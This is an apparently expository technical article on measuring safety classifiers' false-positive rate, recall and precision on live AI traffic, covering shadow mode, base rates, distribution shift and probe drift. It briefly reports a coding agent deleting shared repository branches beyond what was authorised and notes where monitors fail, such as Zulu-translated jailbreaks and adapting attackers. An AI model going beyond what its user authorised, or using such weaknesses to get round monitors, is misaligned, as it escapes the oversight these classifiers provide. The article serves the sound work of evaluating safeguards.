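# Estimating the error rates of safety classifiers on production traffic without ground-truth labels

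## The error rates to be estimated and why the labels are missing

A safety classifier is a program that checks whether content passing through an AI service breaks the operator's rules. Most are machine-learning models, ranging from a small calculation on the internal state of the guarded model to a full language model with its own instructions. The classifier scores each item and flags it as a violation when the score passes a threshold. A flag can block a response or stop an agent from running a command, or it can simply be logged.

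A safety classifier can mistakenly flag something harmless or miss a violation. Before letting it block anything, an operator would like to know how often each mistake happens on the operator's own traffic. This is hard to measure because almost no live traffic comes with correct labels.

### What the classifier reads

Some classifiers read only the user's prompt, and others read only the model's response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) explains why Anthropic moved to one that reads both. Its classifiers guard against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers had learned to scatter a forbidden question across the functions of an ordinary-looking program, or to have the model answer in riddles that refer to reagents as food flavourings. Such a response looks harmless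 without the prompt. An "exchange classifier" scores the response in the context of the prompt, and keeps scoring as the model writes.

Agents act by calling tools such as a command line or a mail client, and these actions need to be checked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that judges a coding agent's riskier tool calls before they run. In one incident behind its design, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches of a code repository, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Deleting branches is normal, so whether this deletion was a violation depends on what the user had authorised, which a reader has to work out from the conversation.

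### Shadow mode

An operator can run a classifier on live traffic in shadow mode, which logs its decisions without acting on them, or under enforcement, which lets them take effect. Cloud vendors offer both as settings. Google Cloud has "inspect only" and "inspect and block" in Model Armor, and AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" for trying out a filter before it affects customers. In the AWS example, a filter at its highest strength would block content even when its confidence is low. In detect mode, the log shows that the filter detected violence with low confidence and took no action. The operator can then lower the strength and test again.

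*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a false alarm caught during the shadow phase of an automatic observer in a production agent system. One of the observer's rules treats repeated boilerplate as a sign of fabricated content. On its first production run, the rule fired on a star-rating field shared by about ten legitimate sources. Under enforcement, that error would have recurred every day. The developers fixed it the same day, and the observer then ran for 26 days without firing. That is good evidence that the false alarm was gone, but much weaker evidence that the observer would catch a real fabrication.

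Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system at a far larger scale, in shadow mode on traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation of the same defence. The system has two stages, and the first, which uses little compute, passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second. Counting first-stage alarms as flags would therefore give a rate about a hundred times higher. From here on, a flag means the final decision of the whole system.

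While a classifier runs in shadow mode, violations go through unless another safeguard stops them. The traffic it records also comes from users who have not yet been blocked, and they may behave differently once they are.

### Four cells and five rates

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, an exchange being one prompt with its response. Of these, 0.01% are violations, which makes 1,000 a day. The classifier flags 80% of the violations and 0.05% of the harmless exchanges. These numbers are invented, though the share flagged is of the same order as the one Cunningham and colleagues measured. Sorting the day's traffic by what each exchange was and what the classifier decided gives a confusion table:

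| | Violation | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 (true flags) | about 5,000 (false flags) | about 5,800 |
| Not flagged | 200 (misses) | about 9,994,000 (correct passes) | about 9,994,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Five rates come out of this table, and most confusion in the subject comes from mixing them up.

- **Prevalence** is the share of all traffic that consists of violations: 1,000 in 10 million, or 0.01%.
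- **Flag rate** is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly: about 5,800 in 10 million, or 0.058%.
- **Recall** is the share of violations that the classifier flags: 800 in 1,000, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the remaining 20%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags: about 5,000 in 9,999,000, or 0.05%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are violations: 800 in about 5,800, or just under 14%.

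The false-positive rate and precision both describe false alarms, but they divide by different totals. In the example, one harmless exchange in 2,000 is flagged, yet 86% of the day's flags are wrong. An ordinary user cares about the false-positive rate because it is the chance that any one harmless exchange will be blocked. A reviewer working through a queue of flags cares about precision.

Overall accuracy is close to useless here. The classifier gets about 5,200 exchanges wrong out of 10 million, so it is 99.95% accurate. A classifier that never flagged anything would make 1,000 errors and score 99.99%.

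In shadow mode, the operator sees only how many exchanges the classifier flagged and how many it passed (the right-hand column of the top two rows). The operator must estimate the four inner cells.

### Why precision falls when violations are rare

True flags make up a share of traffic equal to prevalence times recall. False flags make up a share equal to the harmless fraction times the false-positive rate. Precision is the true flags divided by both together:

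precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

In the running example, the numerator of precision is 0.0001 × 0.8, or 0.00008. False flags add about 0.0005 to the denominator, so precision is about 14%. On a benchmark of 20,000 items, half of them violations, the same classifier flags 8,000 of the 10,000 violations and 5 of the 10,000 harmless items, and its precision is above 99.9%. Recall and the false-positive rate are the same in both cases, so precision differs only because violations make up a larger share of the benchmark.

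The same identity is easier to reason with as odds. The odds that a flagged item is a violation equal the odds for any item before the classifier ran, multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. In the example that ratio is 0.8 / 0.0005, or 1,600, so a flag is strong evidence. But the starting odds are 1 to 9,999, and multiplying them by 1,600 raises them only to about 1 to 6. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, roughly a sixth of its current value. Raising recall to 100% would only increase precision from 14% to about 17%.

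OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) illustrates this with medical testing. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, the same prevalence as in the running example, a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Published detectors behave as the identity predicts. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. The fine-tuned detector that ranks highest in this comparison has a precision of 0.893 when one item in ten is an attack, 0.431 at one in a hundred and 0.070 at one in a thousand. The identity gives all three figures when the ratio of recall to false-positive rate is fixed at about 75.

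In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session about 88% of the time. But when 2% of sessions contained attacks, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for each true one.

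A benchmark can also be too small to estimate precision well, even when the classifier makes no false flags on it. In *SITO*, a commissioned test of a commercial text-safety service, Tuzhykov (2026) measured precision between 95.7% and 100% on balanced English test sets covering six kinds of harm. For payment fraud, the service flagged none of about 115 harmless messages, but that result is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 3.2%. Combining that upper limit with the lower limit for recall, Tuzhykov calculated a conservative lower bound on precision of 19.5% if one message in a hundred is harmful. Across the six categories, the bounds ranged from about 8% to 20%. These bounds are pessimistic by construction, and the true precision could be far higher, but the test sets are too small to show whether it is.

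The identity is arithmetic and holds for any traffic, provided that all its inputs describe that traffic. Its result becomes a prediction when the recall and false-positive rate come from a benchmark, because live traffic may contain harder violations and more unusual harmless items than the benchmark did. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of agent behaviour, uses the same formula to report precision at a chosen base rate. This is better than reporting the benchmark's own precision, but it still assumes that the benchmark's recall and false-positive rate hold on live traffic.

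### Messages, conversations, users and tool calls

None of these rates means anything until someone says what is being counted. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.01% of messages did. For signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. Both members of each pair describe the same service, and they differ by a factor of five or seven. (OpenAI's figures on suicide make a poor comparison, since the count of messages includes implicit signs and the count of users includes only explicit ones.)

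The classifier's error rates also depend on the unit, and one can improve while another worsens. Suppose the 10 million exchanges in the running example form 2 million conversations of five exchanges each, and the 1,000 violations fall in 250 of those conversations, four in each. Suppose also that a conversation counts as flagged if the classifier flags any exchange in it. If the misses are independent, recall rises from 80% to 99.8%, because the classifier misses a violating conversation only if it misses all four violations in it. But the false flags fall almost entirely on separate harmless conversations, about 5,000 of them, so precision drops from 14% to just under 5%. If the classifier instead fails on the same kind of wording every time, its misses cluster in the same conversations and recall stays near 80%.

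Agents make the problem worse because one request can set off a long run of actions. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) reports that a single request can involve dozens of steps, each of which an operator can check. Anthropic's classifier for its coding agent wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls in a sample of real internal traffic. At that rate, if the errors are independent, a session with 26 checked calls has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one wrongful block, and a session with 100 has about a one-in-three chance. The share of sessions interrupted can therefore be much higher than 0.4%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that at one customer about 10% of sessions include a denial. That figure can't be derived from the 0.4% rate, because the two come from different users and some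 of the denials were presumably right.

The rule for combining step-level flags into a verdict on the whole session matters for the same reason. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, flags a session if it flags any step. When Abbasi and colleagues ran it with an open model on one benchmark, this rule flagged 84.7% of hijacked sessions and 22.1% of the others.

A larger unit, such as a conversation, can be a violation even when none of its parts is. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that signs of risk can be spread across messages and become clear only over time. A reviewer who labels such messages one by one may correctly pass every one, even though the conversation as a whole calls for intervention. The labeled unit therefore has to match what the classifier would block. In the running example, that is the exchange. The labels of Cunningham and colleagues also describe whole exchanges, even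 though the classifier makes predictions token by token.

### What counts as the right answer

Safety classifiers are judged against a written policy, whereas medical tests often have a reference standard such as a biopsy. In this field, "ground truth" means what a careful reader would conclude from applying the policy to the item, so the same item can violate one policy and not another. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) give two common reasons why deployed safety classifiers fail, one of which is that the classifier applies the policy it learned in training when the operator wanted a different one.

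Tuzhykov's test shows how much the error rates can depend on the definition of harmful. Its policy counts a message as harmful if it comes from the perpetrator, if a victim describes harm that is happening now, or if a third party reports a specific ongoing case. A victim's account of a scam that is over counts as harmless. Under this policy, the service flagged 91% of the harmful messages, across all languages, and 1.6% of the harmless ones. If an operator wanted to catch only perpetrators, the 365 harmful messages from victims and third parties would count as harmless, and the service had flagged 300 of them. With the same decisions by the service, recall would rise to 95% and the false-positive rate to 21%.

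Reviewers disagree even when the policy is fixed. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, on how its model should respond in sensitive conversations, and had clinicians rate responses as desirable or undesirable. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. *PreAct-Bench* had annotators rate agent behaviour from 0 to 5 and reports an agreement coefficient of about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Tuzhykov dropped 22 test cases as ambiguous, but live traffic still contains such cases, and the classifier has to decide them. Some disagreement is reviewer error, which separate methods can correct for. The rest arises because the policy does not settle the case, and more review cannot fix that.

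### Why nobody labels the traffic

The most obvious obstacle is the volume of traffic. CTV News reported in 2026 that OpenAI's products have more than 1 billion active users. At thirty seconds an exchange, reading one day of traffic from even the modest service in the running example would take about 83,000 hours, a full working day for more than 10,000 people. A model judge, a language model that applies the written policy in place of a human reviewer, is much cheaper but adds its own mistakes.

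Sampling reduces the number of exchanges to label, but violations are rare. A random sample of 10,000 exchanges from the running example would contain one violation on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Anthropic met this problem with its coding agent. It had 10,000 real tool calls for measuring false alarms but only 52 real dangerous actions for measuring misses, because each one required the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to capture and label it. The classifier missed around nine of the 52 (17%), and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic could generate as many synthetic attacks as it liked, but in its later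 post it warned readers not to take the 7% miss rate on one such set as the miss rate on real traffic.

Privacy also limits labeling. When Anthropic compared real sessions for that post, it used only accounts that had opted in to such use of their data, and people who opt in may not resemble those who don't. Some customers' contracts rule out human reading altogether. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) describes this restriction for services that promise to retain no data or to give their operators no access.

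"Without labels" covers two different situations. In the first, people or a model judge can label some hundreds or thousands of items a week, out of tens of millions. The operator has to choose which items to label, and can put a margin of error on the result. In the second, the operator cannot get any labels for its own traffic. It has only the classifier's outputs, perhaps the outputs of other detectors, and labelled data from somewhere else. Any error rate it reports then depends on an assumption about how these relate to its own traffic, and it has no labels from that traffic to check the assumption against.

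## What flag counts in shadow mode show by themselves

Suppose an operator has run a classifier in shadow mode for a day and nobody has labeled anything. The log gives the flag rate, which mixes true flags with false ones:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

This is one equation with three unknowns, so the operator can't solve it. But it rules out many combinations of values and gives useful limits on both the false-positive rate and precision.

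### Bounds from the flag rate

There can't be more false flags than flags. False flags make up a share of traffic equal to (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate, so this product is at most the flag rate. Dividing by (1 − prevalence) gives an upper bound:

false-positive rate ≤ flag rate / (1 − prevalence)

There also can't be more true flags than violations, so precision can be no higher than the number of violations divided by the number of flags:

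precision ≤ prevalence / flag rate

In the running example, the classifier flags about 5,800 of 10 million exchanges, and 1,000 exchanges are violations. The false-positive rate would be highest if every flag were wrong, at 5,800 in 9,999,000, or 0.058%. It would be lowest if all 1,000 violations were flagged, which would leave 4,800 wrong flags and a rate of 0.048%. The true rate is 0.05%. Precision would be highest if every violation were flagged, at 1,000 in 5,800, or about 17%. The true precision is just under 14%.

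These calculations use the prevalence, which the operator doesn't know. This hardly affects the upper bound on the false-positive rate, because dividing by 0.9999 or by 0.99 gives almost the same answer. The operator can avoid using prevalence altogether by assuming that the classifier is at least as likely to flag a violation as a harmless item. The false-positive rate then can't exceed the flag rate, because the flag rate is a weighted average of recall and the false-positive rate.

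The bound on precision is much more sensitive. One way to deal with this is to try several values, as Tuzhykov does by reporting precision at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. Doing the same with the 5,800 flags of the running example gives these limits:

| Assumed prevalence | Violations a day | False-positive rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100 | 0.057% to 0.058% | at most 1.7% | no limit |
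| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.048% to 0.058% | at most 17% | no limit |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 0.008% to 0.058% | at most 86% | no limit |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0% to 0.058% | no limit | at most 58% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0% to 0.059% | no limit | at most 5.8% |

The upper bound on the false-positive rate barely changes when prevalence varies by a factor of a thousand. Precision could be almost anything unless the operator has outside reasons to think violations are rarer than flags.

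Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) used the same kind of argument for its COVID-19 infection survey in *Accuracy and confidence* (2021). Hundreds of thousands of tests over the summer of 2020 had produced very few positives, so false positives had to be rare too. ONS put the test's specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate, at 99.995% or higher. This means at most one false positive in every 20,000 tests of uninfected people. ONS incorrectly described it as one wrong result in every 20,000 positive results, which would be a claim about precision that a low count of positives can't support.

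The bounds describe the traffic in the log, and a short log may be unrepresentative by chance. The observer in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* went 26 days without a flag. If days are independent, that record is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with false alarms on as many as 11% of days. At millions of exchanges a day, sampling error is negligible.

### Low flag rates and misses

A low flag rate limits how much enforcement could annoy users. In the running example, enforcement would block at most 5,800 harmless exchanges a day on the logged traffic, regardless of prevalence or the classifier's accuracy.

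A low flag rate is not evidence that the classifier catches violations, since a classifier that flags nothing has the lowest rate possible. If the classifier in the running example stopped catching violations entirely, its daily flags would fall from about 5,800 to about 5,000. That drop is too large to be chance, but a change in harmless traffic could easily produce it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that thresholds that flagged 1% of one collection of public chats flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another, although toxic conversations had been filtered out of both. The one exception is when the operator knows that violations outnumber flags, as in the lower rows of the table above, because the classifier must then be missing some.

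In the two-stage classifier that Anthropic built for its coding agent, a drop in flags came with a rise in missed dangerous actions. The fast first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless tool calls and missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions. Adding the slower second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. An operator with only the flag log would have seen a large drop in flags and probably taken it as an improvement, because measuring the misses required labeled dangerous actions.

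Comparing a new classifier with one that already blocks doesn't give its error rate either. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber runs new policies for its customer-facing agents in shadow mode beside the active ones. Uber uses block rates and disagreements between the two policies to find examples worth investigating, and the paper warns against reading either as an error rate. When two policies disagree about an item, one of them is wrong, but the log doesn't show which. The comparison also misses any mistake that both policies make.

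A very high flag rate is more informative, because it can rule a classifier out without any labels. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the predecessor of the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested. An early prototype of that predecessor refused about 44% of traffic to the chatbot site Claude.ai. Even if 1% of that traffic deserved a refusal, which seems high for a system aimed at weapons of mass destruction, the prototype would have refused at least 43% of the harmless traffic.

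### Anthropic's production figures

Sharma and colleagues then built an improved system with a narrower policy covering chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations from Claude.ai's Free and Pro users. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, compared with the unguarded model. Anthropic said in its announcement that the rise was not statistically significant.

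The classifiers may still have added refusals. The published error bars cover each system's refusal rate separately. If the unguarded model refuses around 1% of conversations, the noise in two separate samples of 5,000 is enough to hide a rise of this size. If both systems handled the same conversations, counting the ones that only the classifiers blocked would be more sensitive. Nineteen such cases in 5,000 would put the added refusal rate between 0.24% and 0.59%, at 95% confidence.

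An increase in refusals also differs from a flag rate, because flags on exchanges that the model already refused don't add to the increase. An operator in shadow mode can log the model's own refusals next to the flags, then count only the flags on exchanges that the model answered. Enforcement would turn those into new refusals.

Even when the average flag rate is low, classifiers can flag a few users much more often. Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase they caused on general traffic. On the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the false-positive rate was 26%. The bound on the false-positive rate holds within any slice of traffic, so an operator can compute it separately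 for each customer, language or topic. It is looser in slices where violations are common.

The later system, from Cunningham and colleagues, flagged 0.05% of queries in shadow mode, out of the roughly 5.5% that its first stage had escalated. These two counts don't show whether the system was right to clear the other escalated queries.

The paper compares the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the difference as an 87% drop. The comparison is weak because the older figure is an increase in refusals per conversation under a chemical-weapons policy, while the newer one is a share of queries under a policy that also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues report a production refusal rate of 0.073% for their own implementation of the older design, and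 the drop from that rate to 0.05% is about a third.

Two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one. A single exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production queries, and a two-stage version without the final system's probe of the model's internal state refused 0.036%. These differences are hard to interpret because the paper compares refusal rates from the first week after deployment, and the systems did not all guard the same model. Without reviewing the flags, it is also impossible to tell whether the final system's extra flags were false alarms or violations that the others missed.

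For the older design and the single exchange classifier, the team had set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chats. The rates on production traffic were lower, by a factor of about 1.4 for the older design and 2.6 for the exchange classifier. For the two-stage version, the 0.1% applied only to the second stage, so its production rate would be lower even on identical traffic. WildChat was therefore adequate for estimating the order of magnitude, though production traffic can differ from it for several reasons.

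These are all flag rates or refusal rates. The paper doesn't report what share of the flags a reviewer confirmed as violations. If one query in 100,000 was a real violation, precision was at most 2%, but if at least one in 2,000 was, the flag rate places no upper limit on precision.

Readers have nonetheless treated the 0.05% flag rate as a false-positive rate. Anthropic's post calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries, and United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports it as a "false positive rate". The two rates can be equal only if the traffic contained no violations, or if the system flagged violations no more often than harmless queries. The flag rate is fine as an upper limit on the false-positive rate, and confusing the two matters little for judging user friction. It matters more when calculating precision. Suppose prevalence were 0.05%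 and recall 80%. True flags would then be 0.04% of traffic, and with a flag rate of 0.05%, precision would be 80%. Using 0.05% as the false-positive rate instead gives a precision of about 44%, because it counts the true flags a second time as false ones.

### What shadow mode cannot observe

A shadow log contains only traffic in which the classifier never blocked anyone. Blocking changes what users, agents and attackers do next, so error rates measured from the log may differ from those after blocking begins, even if every exchange is labeled perfectly.

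Enforcement prevents some of the later messages that a shadow log would record. Suppose, as before, that the 1,000 violations in the running example fall in 250 conversations, four in each, and that the classifier's misses are independent. The shadow log contains 800 true flags. If a block under enforcement ends the conversation and the user doesn't start another, the classifier would stop nearly all 250 conversations, usually at the first violation, and produce about 250 true flags. About 62 violations would get through, and nearly 690 would never occur. There would still be about 5,000 false flags, since most of those fall in separate conversations. Precision would drop from 14% to under 5% with no change to the classifier, while recall on the violations that did occur would stay at 80%.

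Rephrasing moves the counts in the opposite direction, because a user whose harmless request gets blocked may well try again in different words. If everyone wrongly blocked in the running example tried twice more and was blocked both times, the 5,000 false flags would become 15,000. If most got through on the second attempt, each false flag would delay the user by only a few seconds. The shadow log doesn't show which would happen, because every request in it got an answer.

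Agents also retry after a denial. When Anthropic's classifier blocks a tool call, the coding agent receives the denial and an instruction to find a safer route. After three denials in a row or twenty in a session, the system falls back to manual approval. Anthropic reports that a false positive usually leads to a single retry, which is largely why it considers a 0.4% false-positive rate tolerable. In shadow mode the original command runs, so the log contains no retry and doesn't show whether the alternative would have been safer.

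Shadow mode also produces no user complaints or appeals, because the classifier doesn't block anything. Complaints and appeals are a biased source of labels, but some of them directly identify false alarms.

The most serious gap is that flag counts in shadow mode don't show how attackers would respond to the classifier. While it only logs, they get no signal that it exists and have no reason to work around it, so recall measured on this traffic is recall against people who aren't trying to evade this particular classifier. Sandoval and Topcu list adapting adversaries among the reasons why the traffic that a safety classifier gates shifts over time. Anthropic's public demo of the first Constitutional Classifiers, in February 2025, gives some idea of the effect. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Nobody managed all eight in the first five days, but four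 participants did on the sixth and seventh, even though Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. The demo offered prizes and an automatic grader that told people when they had succeeded, so real attackers would probably need longer.

Measuring these reactions requires blocking some users. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts passive shadow mode with active A/B testing, which routes a fraction of real users through the new system. For most safety-critical networks, it recommends starting with shadow mode and running active tests only once the operator has bounded the risk. Pal and colleagues follow the same order at Uber. A policy that passes shadow evaluation goes through a limited rollout with blocking switched on before it becomes the active policy.

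## Why benchmark error rates change on real traffic

An operator can apply the recall and false-positive rate from a labeled benchmark to live traffic only if the classifier has the same error rates there, which it often doesn't. A held-out test from the same source as the training data won't reveal the difference. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an entry in a competition that included safety classification, describes a fine-tuned classifier that scored 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on the test data, which came from a different distribution.

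### Three kinds of shift

Write x for an item and y for its correct label under the policy. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y) × p(x | y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

In the first split, p(y) is the prevalence of violations, and p(x | y) describes what violations and harmless items look like. In the second, p(x) is the mix of inputs, and p(y | x) is the chance that a given input is a violation.

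A change in prevalence means p(y) differs between the benchmark and live traffic while p(x | y) stays the same. After a news report about a poisoning, for example, three times as many people might ask for the same recipes in the same words. Recall depends only on the violations and the false-positive rate only on the harmless items, so both stay the same as on the benchmark, but precision and the flag rate change. An operator who trusts the two benchmark rates can solve the flag-rate equation for the new prevalence.

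When only the mix of inputs changes, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. For example, a university might adopt a chatbot and send it many more biology questions, each as harmless as before. The classifier's error rate on a particular kind of question doesn't change, but recall, the false-positive rate, precision and the flag rate are averages over many kinds of question, so any of them can.

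After a change in meaning, p(y | x) is different but p(x) is the same. For example, an innocent word may become slang for a drug, or the operator may rewrite the policy. The classifier receives the same items and makes the same decisions, so the flag log and the flag rate stay the same, but any other rate can change. Suppose the operator in the running example widens its policy, so that 500 of the 5,000 false flags and 1,000 exchanges that the classifier passed now count as violations. The day's violations rise from 1,000 to 2,500, recall falls from 80% to 52%, and precision rises from 14% to 22%.

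Live traffic rarely shifts in only one of these ways. When a new jailbreak template spreads, violations become more common and also look different, so recall changes along with prevalence. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that in weather forecasting, today's conditions produce tomorrow's rain, so it makes little sense to imagine more rain while holding the conditions on rainy days fixed. An item's label under a written policy likewise follows from its content. Assuming that only prevalence changes is therefore an approximation, and it is accurate only when violations become more common without changing in character.

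### The false-positive rate as a weighted average

Divide harmless traffic into kinds, such as topics or languages. The overall false-positive rate is the average of the rates on each kind, weighted by its share of harmless traffic:

false-positive rate = share₁ × rate₁ + share₂ × rate₂ + …

Suppose biology questions make up 1% of harmless traffic in the running example, and the classifier flags 3% of them but only 0.02% of everything else. The overall false positive rate is 0.01 × 3% + 0.99 × 0.02%, or about 0.05%, and biology questions produce 60% of the false flags. If biology questions grow to 3% of harmless traffic, the rate rises to 0.03 × 3% + 0.97 × 0.02%, or about 0.11%. The classifier hasn't changed, but daily false flags rise from about 5,000 to about 11,000. With true flags still at 800, precision halves to just under 7%.

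The false positive rate would have been 0.02% on a benchmark with no biology questions among its harmless items, and 3% on one whose harmless items were all biology questions. Both figures are correct for their benchmarks, but the operator's traffic has a different mix of harmless requests.

The shadow log would show the flag rate doubling, but the operator couldn't tell from the total alone whether students or attackers were responsible. Splitting the log by topic helps. If biology's share of traffic has tripled and the flag rate within biology is still about 3%, the likely explanation is a change in the mix of topics.

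Recall is an average of the same form, taken over kinds of violation.

### From curated prompts to real chats

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much false-positive rates change between curated and real prompts. The team tested four jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals, and a simple baseline that flags text to which the model assigns low probability, on four open chat models. They set every threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, and applied it to 500 harmless prompts from each of two collections of real chats, ToxicChat and WildChat.

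The false-positive rate did not stay at 5% on real traffic. The MTK detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. Because each threshold was set on only 200 prompts, the rate could reach about 9% by chance, but most of the combinations exceeded that too. Thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave MTK lower false-positive rates, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number.

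Setting the thresholds on real chats brought the false-positive rates back near 5% but lowered recall. A linear classifier on Llama-2's hidden states caught 95% of attacks, averaged over twelve jailbreak families, but flagged 19.8% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. With a threshold set on ToxicChat, it flagged 4.0% of harmless prompts and caught 71% of attacks. An operator who combined the 95% recall from one test with the 5% false-positive rate from another would overstate how well the classifier performs at either threshold.

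Recall also varies widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. With its threshold set on real chats, MTK on Llama-2 caught 96% of jailbreaks collected from the internet and 3% of requests translated into Zulu. For one family that appends an optimised suffix to the request, recall rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Even a small change in scores could therefore make recall on such a family very different from the measured value.

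These results cover only public attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors. WildChat's harmless labels came from an automatic process, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. The 5% budget is also about a hundred times the flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported in production. At the stricter 1% setting, which is closer to that rate, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although the best AUROC was 0.962.

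Classifiers that read only the text have had similar trouble. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labeled about 10,000 prompts that people had sent to an open chatbot and found that 7.1% were toxic. OpenAI's moderation tool of the time caught 11.7% of the toxic prompts, and Perspective, a moderation service, caught 2.7%. HateBERT caught 77%, but its precision was 6.3%, below the 7.1% expected from flagging prompts at random. The paper also trained the same small language model on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. Recall was 19% after training on the Jigsaw toxicity dataset and 69% after training on ToxicChat's own data. Since the model and the test were the same, the training data must explain the gap, though the datasets differ in their definitions of toxicity as well as their inputs.

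Guard models have improved since then. *Exstill* (2026) reports F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on ToxicChat for six recent guards, including two from its own authors. Five scored between 74 and 83, and Llama Guard 4 scored 51. ToxicChat has been public since 2023, so some of these guards may have been trained on it. F1 also depends on prevalence, because precision does.

Languages can reorder the guards altogether. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares F1 scores on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts:

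| Guard model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard-8B | 95.4 | 77.4 | 21.1 | 34.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B (strict) | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 75.3 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 74.6 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 50.7 |

NemoGuard has the highest English score in the table but is nearly useless in Arabic. A low F1 can mean that a guard misses violations, flags harmless prompts, or both. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes guards that learn to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, which would raise false alarms. An operator with users in several languages therefore needs a separate recall and false-positive rate for each language.

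Testing on a sample of real traffic avoids much of this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives some evidence from a related problem, predicting how often a new model will misbehave in production. For GPT-5.4, replaying a uniform sample of real traffic gave better predictions than a set of deliberately challenging prompts in six of nine categories of disallowed content. Even with real traffic, the prediction for one behaviour was too low by a factor of 21.

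### When the guarded model changes

Some classifiers are probes, small models that read the hidden states of the guarded model. When the operator updates the guarded model, the probe's inputs change even if users send the same prompts.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on open models of up to 9 billion parameters. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then swapped in an updated version of the model without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine cases, which were mostly moves from a base model to its chat version. In the other nine, mostly updates between chat versions, it at least doubled in two cases and fell by more than half in one. The two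 groups also differed in how the model received the prompt, so the difference in results may not be due to the kind of update.

The false-positive rate rose most on the base-to-chat update of Mistral-7B, from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, so the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, but the scores had shifted relative to the fixed threshold. In the one case where the false-positive rate dropped sharply, recall also dropped, from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC.

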